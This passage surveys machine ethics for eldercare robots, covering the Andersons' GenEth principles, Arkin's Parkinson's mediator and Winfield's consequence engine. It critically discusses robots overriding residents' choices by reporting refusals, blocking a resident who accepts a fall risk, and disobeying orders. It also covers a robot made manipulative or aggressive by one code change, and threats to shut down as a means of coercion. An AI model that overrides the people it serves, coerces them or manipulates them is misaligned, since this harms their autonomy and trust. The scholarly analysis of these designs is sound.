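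In this story the drug is first a matter of beneficence and later of nonmaleficence. This makes intuitive sense, since going without a comfort for too long can hurt. But someone has to tell the robot when the change happens, and as the painkiller example shows, the timing affects how soon it reports him.

### GenEth: finding the duties in a dialogue

For MedEthEx and EthEl, the researchers chose the duties and the scales in advance. The Andersons then wrote GenEth, a program for working them out with an ethicist. It starts with no duties and a principle that ranks every action as equally good. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then cases and the right answer to each. Whenever the answers do not fit the scores, the program prompts the ethicist to explain.

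Anderson and Anderson (2013), in *GENETH*, go through such a dialogue for medication reminders, where the choice is between notifying the overseer and not notifying:

1. Missing the dose will harm the patient, who refuses it. The ethicist answers "notify" and gives harm as the reason. The program infers a duty to minimize harm, scored from −1 to +1.
2. The dose would make the patient a little more comfortable, but the patient does not want it. The ethicist answers "do not notify". The program suggests a duty to minimize benefit, which the ethicist rejects, so it adds a duty to maximize benefit. Now the right action does worse on the only duty involved, so the program asks what speaks in its favor. The ethicist names respect for autonomy and adds it to the harm case too.
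3. The dose would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and again the patient does not want it. The ethicist answers "notify". This case has the same scores as the one about comfort but the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2.

Here the program detects when two verdicts cannot both be right as the cases are scored, but it leaves the moral judgments to the ethicist, who must either change one verdict or point out a difference between the cases. This improves on MedEthEx, because a duty or a finer scale is added only when a case requires it, and anyone can look up which case that was.

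However, the program can only detect contradictions between cases that someone enters. In this dialogue, nobody enters a case in which a patient refuses a vital drug for settled and well-understood reasons. If the ethicist had entered this case and answered "do not notify", its scores would have matched those of the harm case. The program would have reported a contradiction, and the ethicist might have widened the scale for autonomy to resolve it.

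The scores also leave out how likely an outcome is. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a later paper on the same program, calls time and probability "meta-features" and leaves them to other parts of the system, which must supply the current scores. EthEl's entry form handles time this way but has no field for probability. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent a stroke with a one in a hundred chance of happening must decide whether that risk counts as considerable harm, some harm or none.

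### Testing the medication principle

In their paper on healthcare agents, Anderson and Anderson print the principle that GenEth learned for medication reminders. Harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. Writing ΔH, ΔB and ΔA for the differentials on minimizing harm, maximizing benefit and respecting autonomy, notifying is preferable if at least one of these clauses holds:

1. ΔH ≥ 1
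2. ΔB ≥ 3
3. ΔH ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1

In one example, notifying prevents harm (+1) but goes against the patient's autonomy (−1), while not notifying does the reverse. Subtracting the scores for not notifying from those for notifying gives differentials of 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy. These values satisfy the harm clause, so the robot notifies.

The harm clause does not include autonomy, and not notifying can score at most +1 on autonomy. The principle therefore treats the MedEthEx patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds the same as one who refuses because of a misunderstanding, and the robot reports the refusal. MedEthEx would have accepted it because it gave special standing to fully autonomous refusals.

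In this dilemma, the principle from the dialogue, before Anderson and Anderson added new cases, gives the same responses as the earlier one only for refusals that are not fully autonomous. They write that the two give equivalent responses, but of the nine fully autonomous refusals that MedEthEx accepted, the medication principle would require reporting seven, all those in which the patient faces some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

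This result may be acceptable for a robot that can only send a message. Most nurses would want to know that a resident had stopped taking a drug that keeps her alive, whatever her reasons, and they can still respect her decision. The result is harder to accept if she has already settled the matter with her doctor, although the doctor can then remove the drug from the schedule. It is also harder to accept if she has asked the robot to keep the matter private, because no autonomy score can outweigh a harm differential of 1, so nothing she says to the robot can stop the message. The principle would also be dangerous in a robot with stronger options than e-mail.

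After the three cases above, the Andersons add a patient who is due a drug with a small benefit and does not respond to the reminder. The robot should notify in this case, although it should not when the patient says no. Their paper on healthcare agents lists "interaction" as a further relevant feature, but the printed principle has no clause for it. The robot can still report the silent patient if silence does not count as a choice, because the differentials are then 0 on harm, 2 on benefit and 0 on autonomy, and the third clause recommends notifying. If silence counts as a refusal, the autonomy differential is −2 and the robot does nothing. So the robot, or whoever sets its scores, must first be able to tell a resident who is declining to answer from one who has not heard or is unwell.

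Like the low-stakes clause in MedEthEx, the third clause can prefer the worse of two actions. This matters once a robot has more than two options, because the principle is not transitive, contrary to the Andersons' description. Under a transitive principle, if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, then the first is preferable to the third, which would allow a robot to sort a list of actions from best to worst. If three actions differ only in how well they prevent harm, with scores of −1, 0 and +1, the clause ranks the −1 action above the 0 action and the 0 action above the +1 action, because it tolerates a differential of −1. But it does not rank the −1 action above the +1 action.

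Anderson and Anderson point out this kind of error in an example with a single duty, where a minimum of −1 makes each of two identical actions preferable to the other. They raise the minimum to 1 there, but did not make the same correction to the medication principle. The flaw rarely shows with only two actions and the usual scores, but a robot that ranks many actions needs a principle without it.

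### A robot that ranks everything it could do

The next robot does rank many actions. The Andersons built it with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give it six possible actions:

- charge its battery;
- look for tasks;
- engage a person who has been still for a long time;
- remind a person to take medication;
- warn a person that it will notify the overseer;
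- notify the overseer.

The robot's seven duties are to honor its commitments, keep itself ready for use, prevent harm, do good, respect autonomy, avoid long periods without interaction, and keep people from staying immobile for too long.

The robot's sensors provide perceptions, such as a low battery, a dose that is due or a refused medication. The program uses them to fill in a table with a row for each action and a column for each duty. It then ranks the actions using the principle, and the robot carries out the top-ranked one. The program repeats these steps when the perceptions change, so the robot can leave its charger because of a missed dose or end a round of visits because its battery is low.

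This design treats a refusal better than EthEl did in one respect. In a sample table, warning scores −1 on autonomy while notifying scores −2, which favors warning a resident before reporting her. The warning gives her the chance to take the drug, explain herself or object, but it can also work as a threat. A resident who takes a tablet because she does not want the nurse to hear about it is hardly choosing freely.

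MedEthEx could record how well a patient understood what they were refusing, but the wider scale still cannot. The difference between −1 and −2 reflects how much the robot's action intrudes, so the program records a considered refusal and a confused one in the same way, as a refused medication.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents a simulated and a physical version of the robot. None of the robot's six actions involves giving a drug by force.

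### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate GenEth's principles. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In the Andersons' version, ethicists answer questions about ethical dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The Andersons chose ethicists to hold the machine to a higher standard than ordinary human behavior.

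Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88 percent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on every question. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed on 95 out of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

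About 60 percent of the questions were cases on which the Andersons had trained GenEth. The program reproduces the answers to those cases by design, so these questions show whether other ethicists share the judgments used in the training. Four outsiders largely did, which matters because the method assumes a consensus. Only the remaining 11 or so questions, fewer than three for each domain, test whether the principles give good answers in new cases.

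The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx handled. The Andersons respond that this domain is ethically sensitive and that an autonomous system is less likely to work in it. They found a clearer consensus on medication reminders. But they had justified EthEl's principle by treating the two dilemmas as analogous. If ethicists are less sure when to challenge a refusal of treatment, that should also lower confidence in a robot whose principle is based on that dilemma.

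The Andersons expect that they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might remove some misunderstandings, and it would also make agreement more likely by pointing the ethicists to the features that the program uses. A robot in a care home would have to identify those features itself. The test does not measure whether a robot can do this, or whether residents agree with the answers.

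### Whether ethicists' intuitions are enough

Ethicists supply both the training cases and the standard for the test, so the test cannot reveal a mistake they share. This makes the objection to relying on intuition more pressing here than it was for an adviser whose advice the user could ignore. Hooker and Kim point out that unreliable human judgment is one of the main reasons for automating decisions, so it is odd to build the machine's ethics out of human intuitions. They also object to the Andersons' rule that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree, because a robot may have to act in such a case and doing nothing is also a choice.

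Their alternative is deontological, which means that it starts from rules of conduct. They put the agent's plan, including the reasons for it, through three tests:

- The agent must be able to believe, rationally, that the reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way.
- The plan must not interfere with other people's plans, unless those people have given informed consent.
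- Among the actions that pass the other tests, the agent must be able to believe that this one produces at least as much good as any other.

Hooker and Kim apply their tests to the case in which a drug would make a patient slightly more comfortable but the patient does not want it. The Andersons' answer is "do not notify", because a small benefit does not outweigh autonomy. Hooker and Kim deny that autonomy is at stake, because a message to the supervisor does not prevent the patient from doing anything. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but Hooker and Kim do not count this preference as a plan. They also assume that notifying does more good than staying silent, so their tests favor notifying.

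They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges when the robot reports a missed dose. In an invented example, a resident may not go on an outing that day. Reporting her could interfere with her plan to go, and if she has never agreed to the arrangement, it would violate her autonomy. But suppose she agreed to the reporting when she moved in and understood the consequences. Any coherent plan she makes to go on the outing then includes taking the drug first. If she skips the dose, she has not met the conditions of her own plan, so the report does not interfere with it.

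Under the resulting rule, the robot notifies the supervisor if the patient has given informed consent to notification and has not taken the drug on time. Staff must make sure the patient understands the arrangement, perhaps by talking it through instead of handing over a stack of papers. The patient must also have realistic alternatives to agreeing.

The advantage of this approach is that the resident knows beforehand what the robot will do and has had a say in it, a step that EthEl's design lacks. But the claim that a report on its own never affects autonomy is hard to accept. A resident might plan to discuss the side effects with her doctor on Friday, before anyone records her as refusing, or to tell her daughter about her condition in her own time. A report sent today would prevent her from doing either. Consent is also less meaningful in a home where the robot serves every room and the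 only alternative is to live somewhere else.

The Andersons openly defend their reliance on ethicists. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote from *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), they write of "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". They argue that ethicists agree more than people suppose, because discussion centres on difficult issues rather than resolved ones, much as newspapers report disasters more than good news. They also think it is easier to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show whether they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

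This is a fair defense of the easy cases, and the Ethical Turing Test gives it some support. It is a weaker reply to Misselhorn (2019), who argues in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* that those who need care, their relatives and their caregivers should say which values matter to them. On Misselhorn's account, a rule from experts is the same for every resident, although one may welcome a call to the nurse and another may resent it. More agreement among ethicists would still produce one rule for both residents.

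The Andersons' rule about disagreement is also difficult to apply to a refusal. When a robot should not make a decision itself, the obvious way to hand it over is to notify a human, but the ethicists would be disagreeing about whether to do that.

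## A robot that steps in between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers

In the Andersons' designs, the robot deals with one resident, and a nurse gets involved only when the robot sends a message. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his students worked on a robot that sits in the room while a patient and a caregiver talk, and is meant to speak or gesture when the conversation threatens someone's dignity. It doesn't hand out medication or report anyone.

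### Why caregivers misread people with Parkinson's

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces a person's control over their muscles, including those of the face. Many patients develop facial masking early on, which means their expression stays blank whatever they feel. Arkin notes in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* that they can still talk, but with some loss of intonation. A caregiver therefore loses most of the nonverbal signs of the patient's mood.

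Parkinson's can reduce facial expression, a symptom called masking, and caregivers tend to misjudge patients who have it. Research cited in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) found that even experienced caregivers judge patients with masking to be more depressed, less outgoing and less mentally able than patients without it. Pettinati and Arkin (2019) describe a caregiver who tells a quiet patient that she seems depressed and may need more support. The patient is keeping to her treatment and feels good about her independence, but she doesn't want to contradict someone whose care she needs.

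A health worker who mistakes a patient's masked face for depression could enter the patient's fully autonomous refusal into MedEthEx as a doubtful one, and so reverse the program's advice.

### From permission to fire to six rules

Arkin designed the original ethical governor for military robots. It checked any lethal action against constraints derived from international humanitarian law, and could approve one only by setting a permission-to-fire variable to "true". The review *Machine Ethics* calls it the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor, although nobody had tested it on real robots. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) argued that eldercare also needs this kind of enforcement. Other researchers have since designed governors that let a robot make exceptions to its rules.

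A robot mediator has to act when a conversation goes wrong, and constraints that only veto actions can't make it do so. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules that trigger words and gestures. If no rule applies, the robot stays out of the conversation.

The design uses microphones, a pressure sensor in the patient's seat and a camera. It also takes in the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions, which supply a list of risks specific to that patient. Software turns these inputs into true-or-false statements, such as "the patient's voice is over the threshold". Each rule uses one or two of these statements. A rule can be a prohibition, for something that should not happen, or an obligation, for something that must.

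Shim and Arkin took the rules from guidance on anger and from work on rapport in therapy. The guidance included advice from the American Psychological Association, an article on angry patients from the Healthcare Providers Service Organization, and a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. The work on rapport was by Linda Tickle-Degnen, an occupational therapy researcher at Tufts University and a partner in the project.

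| Rule | Type | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | Anger guidance |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | Anger guidance |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | Anger guidance |
| Quiet or withdrawn | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays below a threshold for a set time | Rapport research |
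| Staying | Obligation | The patient is out of the seat for longer than a set time | Rapport research |
| Safety | Obligation | The patient or the caregiver is in a situation on the list of risks | Substance abuse manual and rapport research |

The substance abuse manual is an odd model for Parkinson's care. Staff who follow it name the unacceptable behavior, say that it is not allowed and explain the consequences. A patient whose face no longer shows frustration must rely mostly on voice and words to express it, and the three anger rules restrict both.

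Five of the six rules also apply only to the patient. A caregiver could yell, swear and interrupt without triggering any of the six, unless this behavior counted as a listed risk.

If several rules fire at once, the governor ranks them in an order set by an expert, with safety first. The robot speaks only one line at a time, chosen at random from those for the highest-ranked rule. It can add gestures for the other rules if they don't need the same moving parts. It also keeps a short history so it can drop a response that has not worked.

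### A patient who stops answering

Suppose a patient has stopped taking an evening tablet that makes her dizzy. While she and her caregiver are sorting the week's medication, the caregiver asks why last week's tablets are still in the box, and the patient says nothing. Shim and Arkin leave the thresholds to be set by experiment, so assume 40 decibels and 30 seconds.

1. The microphone picks up nothing above 40 decibels from the patient, so the software marks "voice under threshold" as true.
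2. After 30 seconds, it marks "quiet time over threshold" as true.
3. The quiet rule requires both statements, so it fires.
4. No other rule has fired, so the governor turns to the responses for quiet patients. It picks one of three at random: asking whether she feels bad, asking her to please answer the questions, or telling a joke.
5. The robot turns its head toward her and delivers the line.

If she still says nothing, the robot can try a different line. If she gets up and stays away from her seat, the staying rule fires, and the robot tells her the session is not finished and asks her to come back.

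The robot's random choice matters because asking whether the patient feels bad gives her a chance to mention the dizziness, while asking her to answer the questions supports the caregiver.

Shim and Arkin recognize that silence can mean a patient does not want to continue. Yet all the robot's responses are meant to bring her back into the conversation, and no rule lets it accept her silence or departure as a decision. The robot could also apply the rule for silence by mistake, because Parkinson's often makes the voice softer. It measures the patient's own average volume before judging whether she is yelling, but Shim and Arkin describe no such baseline for silence.

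### What nine older adults thought of it

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules before anyone tried them on a robot. The expert asked that safety take priority and warned against responses that blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the rules and responses accordingly.

With Michael Pettinati, they then installed the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded it stepping into staged conversations. In an evaluation published in 2017, they showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them. According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they asked about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate.

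In *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*, Torres (2017) reports how nine older adults responded to a robot mediator. They approved of its concern for safety but disliked its commanding, critical tone. One said of being told to calm down by the robot, "I'd smack him." None of them wanted it to have the authority to judge patients or make them feel blamed. They also raised the issue of privacy and asked whether both parties would have consented to a robot mediator.

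The complaint about blame repeats the expert's warning, which suggests that softer wording had not solved the problem. Telling someone to calm down implies that they are too upset, however politely the robot says it. In one scenario Torres describes, a patient shouts in frustration because they can't open a pill bottle. The robot responds to the shouting, but offering to open the bottle would be more useful.

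*Machine Ethics* lists this mediator and GenEth among the only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots known to its authors at the time. But the evaluation covered only nine people's reactions to videos, so it cannot show whether the robot would improve a real conversation or how someone with facial masking would feel about being corrected by it.

### Measuring shame against empathy

The governor was meant for the more extreme situations. For subtler ones, Pettinati and Arkin, in *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, proposed a model that compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy. They adapted it from a psychological model of guilt, which Arkin's laboratory had already used to restrict the weapons of a military robot. In each exchange where the patient feels shame, the model would estimate its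 strength with a formula of roughly this form:

shame = a × (Σ wₖcₖ + t − θ)

Here cₖ is the strength of one component of shame, wₖ is its weight, θ is the patient's threshold for feeling shame, and a and t are constants. The five components are feeling out of place, feeling unaccepted, being stigmatized directly, seeing oneself as flawed, and having a flaw confirmed in front of others. A similar formula for empathy has two components, connecting with the patient and restoring the patient's sense of self.

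Since the patient's face shows little emotion, the model relies mainly on the patient's words, such as "nervous", "deserted" or "worthless". Averted eyes, changes in heart rate and a worsening tremor can add to its estimate of what the patient feels. A caregiver saying "How awful" counts as a little empathy, while naming the patient's feeling ("You seem upset") counts as more.

After each exchange, the robot adds the patient's shame minus the caregiver's empathy to a running total. Suppose the upper limit is 3. If shame is 3 and empathy is 1, the total rises to 2. If the next exchange has a shame of 2 and no empathy, the total reaches 4, so the robot uses a quiet gesture to alert the caregiver.

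Unlike the six rules, this model allows the robot to take the patient's side. If a caregiver makes a humiliating remark when a patient refuses a tablet, the robot responds to the caregiver's failure instead of telling the patient to calm down. The model uses weights only to measure emotions. A high total means that the patient needs a kinder response, but it doesn't indicate whether the caregiver should accept the refusal.

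In their 2018 model, Pettinati and Arkin defined six problem states in a relationship between a more powerful person (the caregiver) and a less powerful one (the patient). In one state, insensitivity, the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, and the robot should encourage empathy. In another, the patient withdraws or pushes the caregiver away, and the robot should try to lift the patient's spirits. Pettinati and Arkin left the weights, thresholds and limits to later studies.

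Detecting these states proved difficult. In 2019, Pettinati and Arkin tested part of the model on recordings of 28 students, each arguing about guns on campus with a member of the research team posing as another participant. The software found only 21 percent of the segments that human raters had marked as insensitive, and about half of its alarms were false. It found 39 percent of the segments marked as showing withdrawal or hostility in the less powerful person, and more than half of those alarms were false. None of the students was chosen for having a masked face or a weakened voice, so patients would probably be harder to read. Pettinati and Arkin concluded that in its early interventions, a robot should assume nothing about how people feel.

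### A fixed rule against emotional manipulation

The project's partners at Tufts worked on a case closer to the Andersons' medication reminders. Wilson, in *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, discusses a scenario developed with Matthias Scheutz and Gordon Briggs. A robot called SAM reminds a woman called Patty to take her medication on a strict schedule. She is distressed and doesn't want to take it. SAM could:

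- exploit her attachment to it, for example by crying or threatening to shut down unless she takes the drug;
- give her the drug itself, which could be battery if she resists;
- try to reason with her;
- express concern and listen to what is worrying her.

Wilson's proposed architecture blocks the first option with a fixed constraint, an idea borrowed from Arkin's governor, so the robot never evaluates how well manipulation would work. This protects Patty's autonomy, since agreeing under threat is hardly a free choice.

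The robot can then choose between the permitted actions by expected utility, adjusted for empathy. Listening may not get the drug taken on time, but it can build trust that helps with later reminders. Wilson suggests that SAM might therefore choose listening over reasoning with her.

Wilson raises the problem of battery but does not give a fixed constraint against force as an example. The utility calculation does include a multiplier that makes harm count for more when it is a means to the goal, but that may not be enough. As an invented example, suppose the dose is worth 10 points and forcing it on Patty does 4 points of harm. Doubling the weight of that harm still leaves force with a score of 2, which is higher than listening if listening scores 1. A fixed constraint would rule out force whatever the scores.

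Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz later developed and evaluated a fully autonomous robot that helps older adults with Parkinson's sort their medication. The person has agreed to do the sorting, so the conflict between Patty and SAM does not arise.

### When the patient's own choice is the source of harm

In the intervening governor, a rule either fires or does not, and the ranking only settles which response comes first. The governor does not weigh duties as MedEthEx does, where a more serious harm can change the advice. The robot's behavior is easy to check because anyone can look up which rule fired and where it came from. The designers still have to make value judgments, such as how long a patient may stay silent before the robot speaks.

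The mediator is most useful when the harm comes from how two people treat each other. Arkin says he wants each of them to understand accurately what the other is experiencing. A caregiver who realizes that a patient is determined rather than depressed can judge her refusal more fairly. But the robot itself cannot judge the refusal or assess how it might harm her.

Suppose the patient calmly says that she is giving up a drug that prevents strokes, and explains why. Because she is not yelling, swearing, interrupting, silent, leaving or showing shame, only the safety rule could apply, and only if the list of risks includes missing that drug. The robot would then say that the situation is not safe and ask the patient and her caregiver to stop what they are doing. That is sensible if she is about to fall, but it does nothing about the missed drug and could cut short her explanation.

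## Robots that simulate the outcome before acting to prevent harm

The Parkinson's mediator responds to things that have already happened in a conversation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wanted a robot that could anticipate harm and intervene before it happened. His team gave it a consequence engine that predicts what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.

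### Why a collision can be the best option

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), a robot and a person are heading for a hole in the ground. For each of its four possible actions, the robot simulates the outcome and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4, and a likely fall into the hole scores 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
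|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here that means moving ahead right and bumping into her, even though the robot would be perfectly safe standing still.

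The team tested the idea on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One carried the engine, and the others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square that only the robot with the engine could detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each up to ten seconds ahead. In the simulations, the other robots kept moving in a straight line, and starting afresh each time limited the resulting errors. The working version used a weighted sum instead of the table.

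The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When one other robot, standing in for a person, headed for the hole, the first robot drove close enough to make it swerve away every time.

The robot had more difficulty when there were two stand-ins to save. In the 33 runs reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), it saved one of them in 16, both in three, and neither in 14. It had time to save one, but it sometimes started toward the first, turned toward the second, and reached neither. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute this to the robot's lack of lasting memory, though they think that always sticking to the first decision would be just as bad. They deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should be based on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

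### Adding instructions to the calculation

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, implemented the idea on Nao, the humanoid robot the Andersons had used. Their "ethical layer" is a simulation-based ethical governor. About once a second, it predicts what would happen if the robot went to each of several places, and it can override the robot's current destination.

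The layer rates the predicted safety of the robot and the person from 0 to 1, depending on how far each would end up from a dangerous spot. At 25 centimeters the rating is 0.5, and at about 36 centimeters it reaches 0.75. The layer then scores each option:

- If the person's safety would be 0.75 or lower, the score is simply the person's safety.
- If it would be higher, the score is the robot's own safety + 0.75 × obedience. Obedience is 1 if the robot follows an order, −1 if it disobeys one, and 0 if nobody has given one.

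Vanderelst and Winfield chose this formula to reproduce Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. They tested it in four experiments, with a second Nao playing the human:

1. The robot started out toward a dangerous location. The human stood still and gave no order. The layer sent the robot to the safe location instead.
2. The human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous location. The robot went.
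3. The human walked toward danger while the robot was heading somewhere safe. The robot left its route and blocked the human's path, ending up closer to the danger than the human did.
4. The human again walked toward danger, but had first ordered the robot to go to the safe location. The robot disobeyed, stopped the human, and then carried out the order.

The fourth experiment comes closest to a refusal of help, but the order was about where the robot should go, and the human never told it to keep out of the way. The setup also didn't distinguish between a person who knew about the danger and one who didn't.

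### What a proof can guarantee

A few successful runs cannot show that a robot will always follow its priorities. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rewrote the consequence engine so they could apply model checking, in which a program tests whether a given statement holds in every possible run of a system.

One study put a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. It proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. One of the two humans fell in with a probability of about 72 percent, largely because the robot's first move took it to a far corner. The study did prove that if the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell in.

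They also checked the engine by itself, giving it four abstract actions with every possible combination of outcomes. It chose an action that put a human in the hole only when all the other actions would do the same.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee than the Andersons' test with ethicists could, but it covers something different, namely whether the engine follows its priorities. Dennis and colleagues point out that someone else has to supply those priorities. If they leave out a person's wishes, a robot proven to follow them will always ignore those wishes. Dennis and colleagues add that the engine treats an outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances, which they consider too simple for many situations, especially conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home.

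### Changing one line of code

The same simulation method can also work against the person it is meant to protect. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), a Nao helps a human, again played by another Nao, choose between two buttons, one that brings a reward and one that brings a penalty. Only the helper knows which is which, and it points to the right button if the human heads for the wrong one.

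The helper scores each option by how well the human would do. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the single line of code that sets this score:

- When the score was the helper's own result, the robot became competitive. It went to the rewarded button itself, sometimes blocking the human's way.
- When the score was the human's result with a minus sign, the robot became aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the right one.

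Vanderelst and Winfield worry most about hackers, but also about dishonest manufacturers and about users or engineers who choose bad settings. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into real robots where safety is critical. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

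To reduce the risk from bad settings, they recommend that users and support engineers have no way to adjust a robot's ethics. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), an earlier version of their work on the ethical layer, listed adaptability among the layer's advantages because different users might need or prefer different settings. Losing that adaptability would matter in a care home, where a resident who would rather risk a fall than be stopped would get the same robot as one who wants to be stopped.

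### A resident who leaves her walking frame behind

As an invented example, suppose a resident walks to the window every afternoon without her walking frame. She knows that she is unsteady and that a fall could break her hip, but she hates the frame. A robot with a consequence engine might score its options like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to resident |
|---|---|
| Stay back | 3 |
| Offer the frame, which she declines | 3 |
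| Walk beside her | 2 |
| Stand in her way until she sits down | 0 |

Under this rule, the robot stands in her way. The table has no column for her wish to walk, so that wish cannot count against blocking her. The size of the risk hardly matters either. Even if staying back scored 1 and blocking her scored 0, she would not be equally safe under every action, so the robot would still block her. Because the engine starts afresh every half second, it would have no record that she had just waved the robot away.

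The hole experiments do not show this problem because the stand-in for the person cannot detect the hole. On Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy, stopping someone from walking into a danger she cannot see does not interfere with her plan. That reasoning does not cover the resident, who can see the danger and has decided to accept it.

The ethical layer handles her better, provided that she speaks. Suppose she says "let me past" and the robot treats this as an order. The robot itself is in no danger, and blocking her would keep her completely safe. Blocking her then scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If her predicted safety while walking is 0.5, letting her past scores 0.5, so the robot should step aside. Had she said nothing, blocking her would have scored 1, and the robot would have stopped her. After an order, blocking wins only if her predicted safety is below 0.25. (This leaves out a small margin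 that the layer requires before it enforces an option.)

This formula gives some weight to a spoken wish, but the weight is the same whether the resident understands the risk or has forgotten that she needs a walking frame. It gives no weight to a resident who gets up and walks without saying anything, which is how many people would express that choice.

### Which dangers are a robot's business

Amanda and Noel Sharkey write in *Granny and the robots* that a robot that can predict danger could turn off a cooker, or gently restrain an older person who is about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard. They warn that restraining people to avoid harm "could be a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Their extreme example is a robot that takes high-calorie food away from someone to prevent obesity. They also say that if robots or smart homes keep people from going out, the result could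 be equivalent to imprisonment without trial.

They accept that it seems right for a robot to stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, but they find it difficult to trust a robot to classify what is dangerous. Better sensors would help, but they would not settle the case of the walking frame, where the robot may judge the danger correctly and still not be entitled to stop her.

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that designers must first define a robot's "sphere of responsibility", meaning the harms it has to avoid or prevent, given its task and abilities. For example, a robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing an accident upstairs, but if it detects one, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. They also suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm from a competent adult's risky behavior, because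 people should be able to make their own decisions and take responsibility for them.

On this view, the resident's walk could be outside the robot's sphere, so the robot would not score its danger at all. That is better than giving the walk a low danger score, which might rise after her next fall. But it depends on her being competent, and Hutler and colleagues doubt that robots should judge whether a patient's decision is autonomous. A human would therefore have to decide in advance which risks are hers to take, and review that decision as her condition changes.

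Some researchers want robots to recognize harms beyond physical injury, including harm to a person's dignity. A designer could account for this by having the robot give a higher danger score to actions that block an older person. However, the researchers describe harm to dignity as harm to a person's perceived social status, so blocking her when she is alone in her room might not count.

The Sharkeys prefer technology adapted closely to one person. They describe a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed for a man with dementia after studying his behavior and consulting his daughter and care workers. The home turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override this. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. The system did not lock the door, but it alerted staff if he went out anyway.

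### Counting lost autonomy as an outcome

If the simulator measures only harm, one remedy is to make it measure lost autonomy too. A German research group has tried this with a simulated nursing home. Its software, SimDem, models nurses, residents with dementia who lose their way, and a smartwatch that gives the residents directions. If its prompts fail a set number of times, the watch calls a nurse to guide the resident. Designers can use the simulation to compare settings before trying a device on anyone.

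Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, call the method ethical compliance quantification. Someone defines a formula for each value, such as safety, and the software calculates it over many simulated runs. The researchers took the simulation's floor plan from a real nursing home and based the simulated residents' wrong turns on a study of eight people with mild to moderate dementia.

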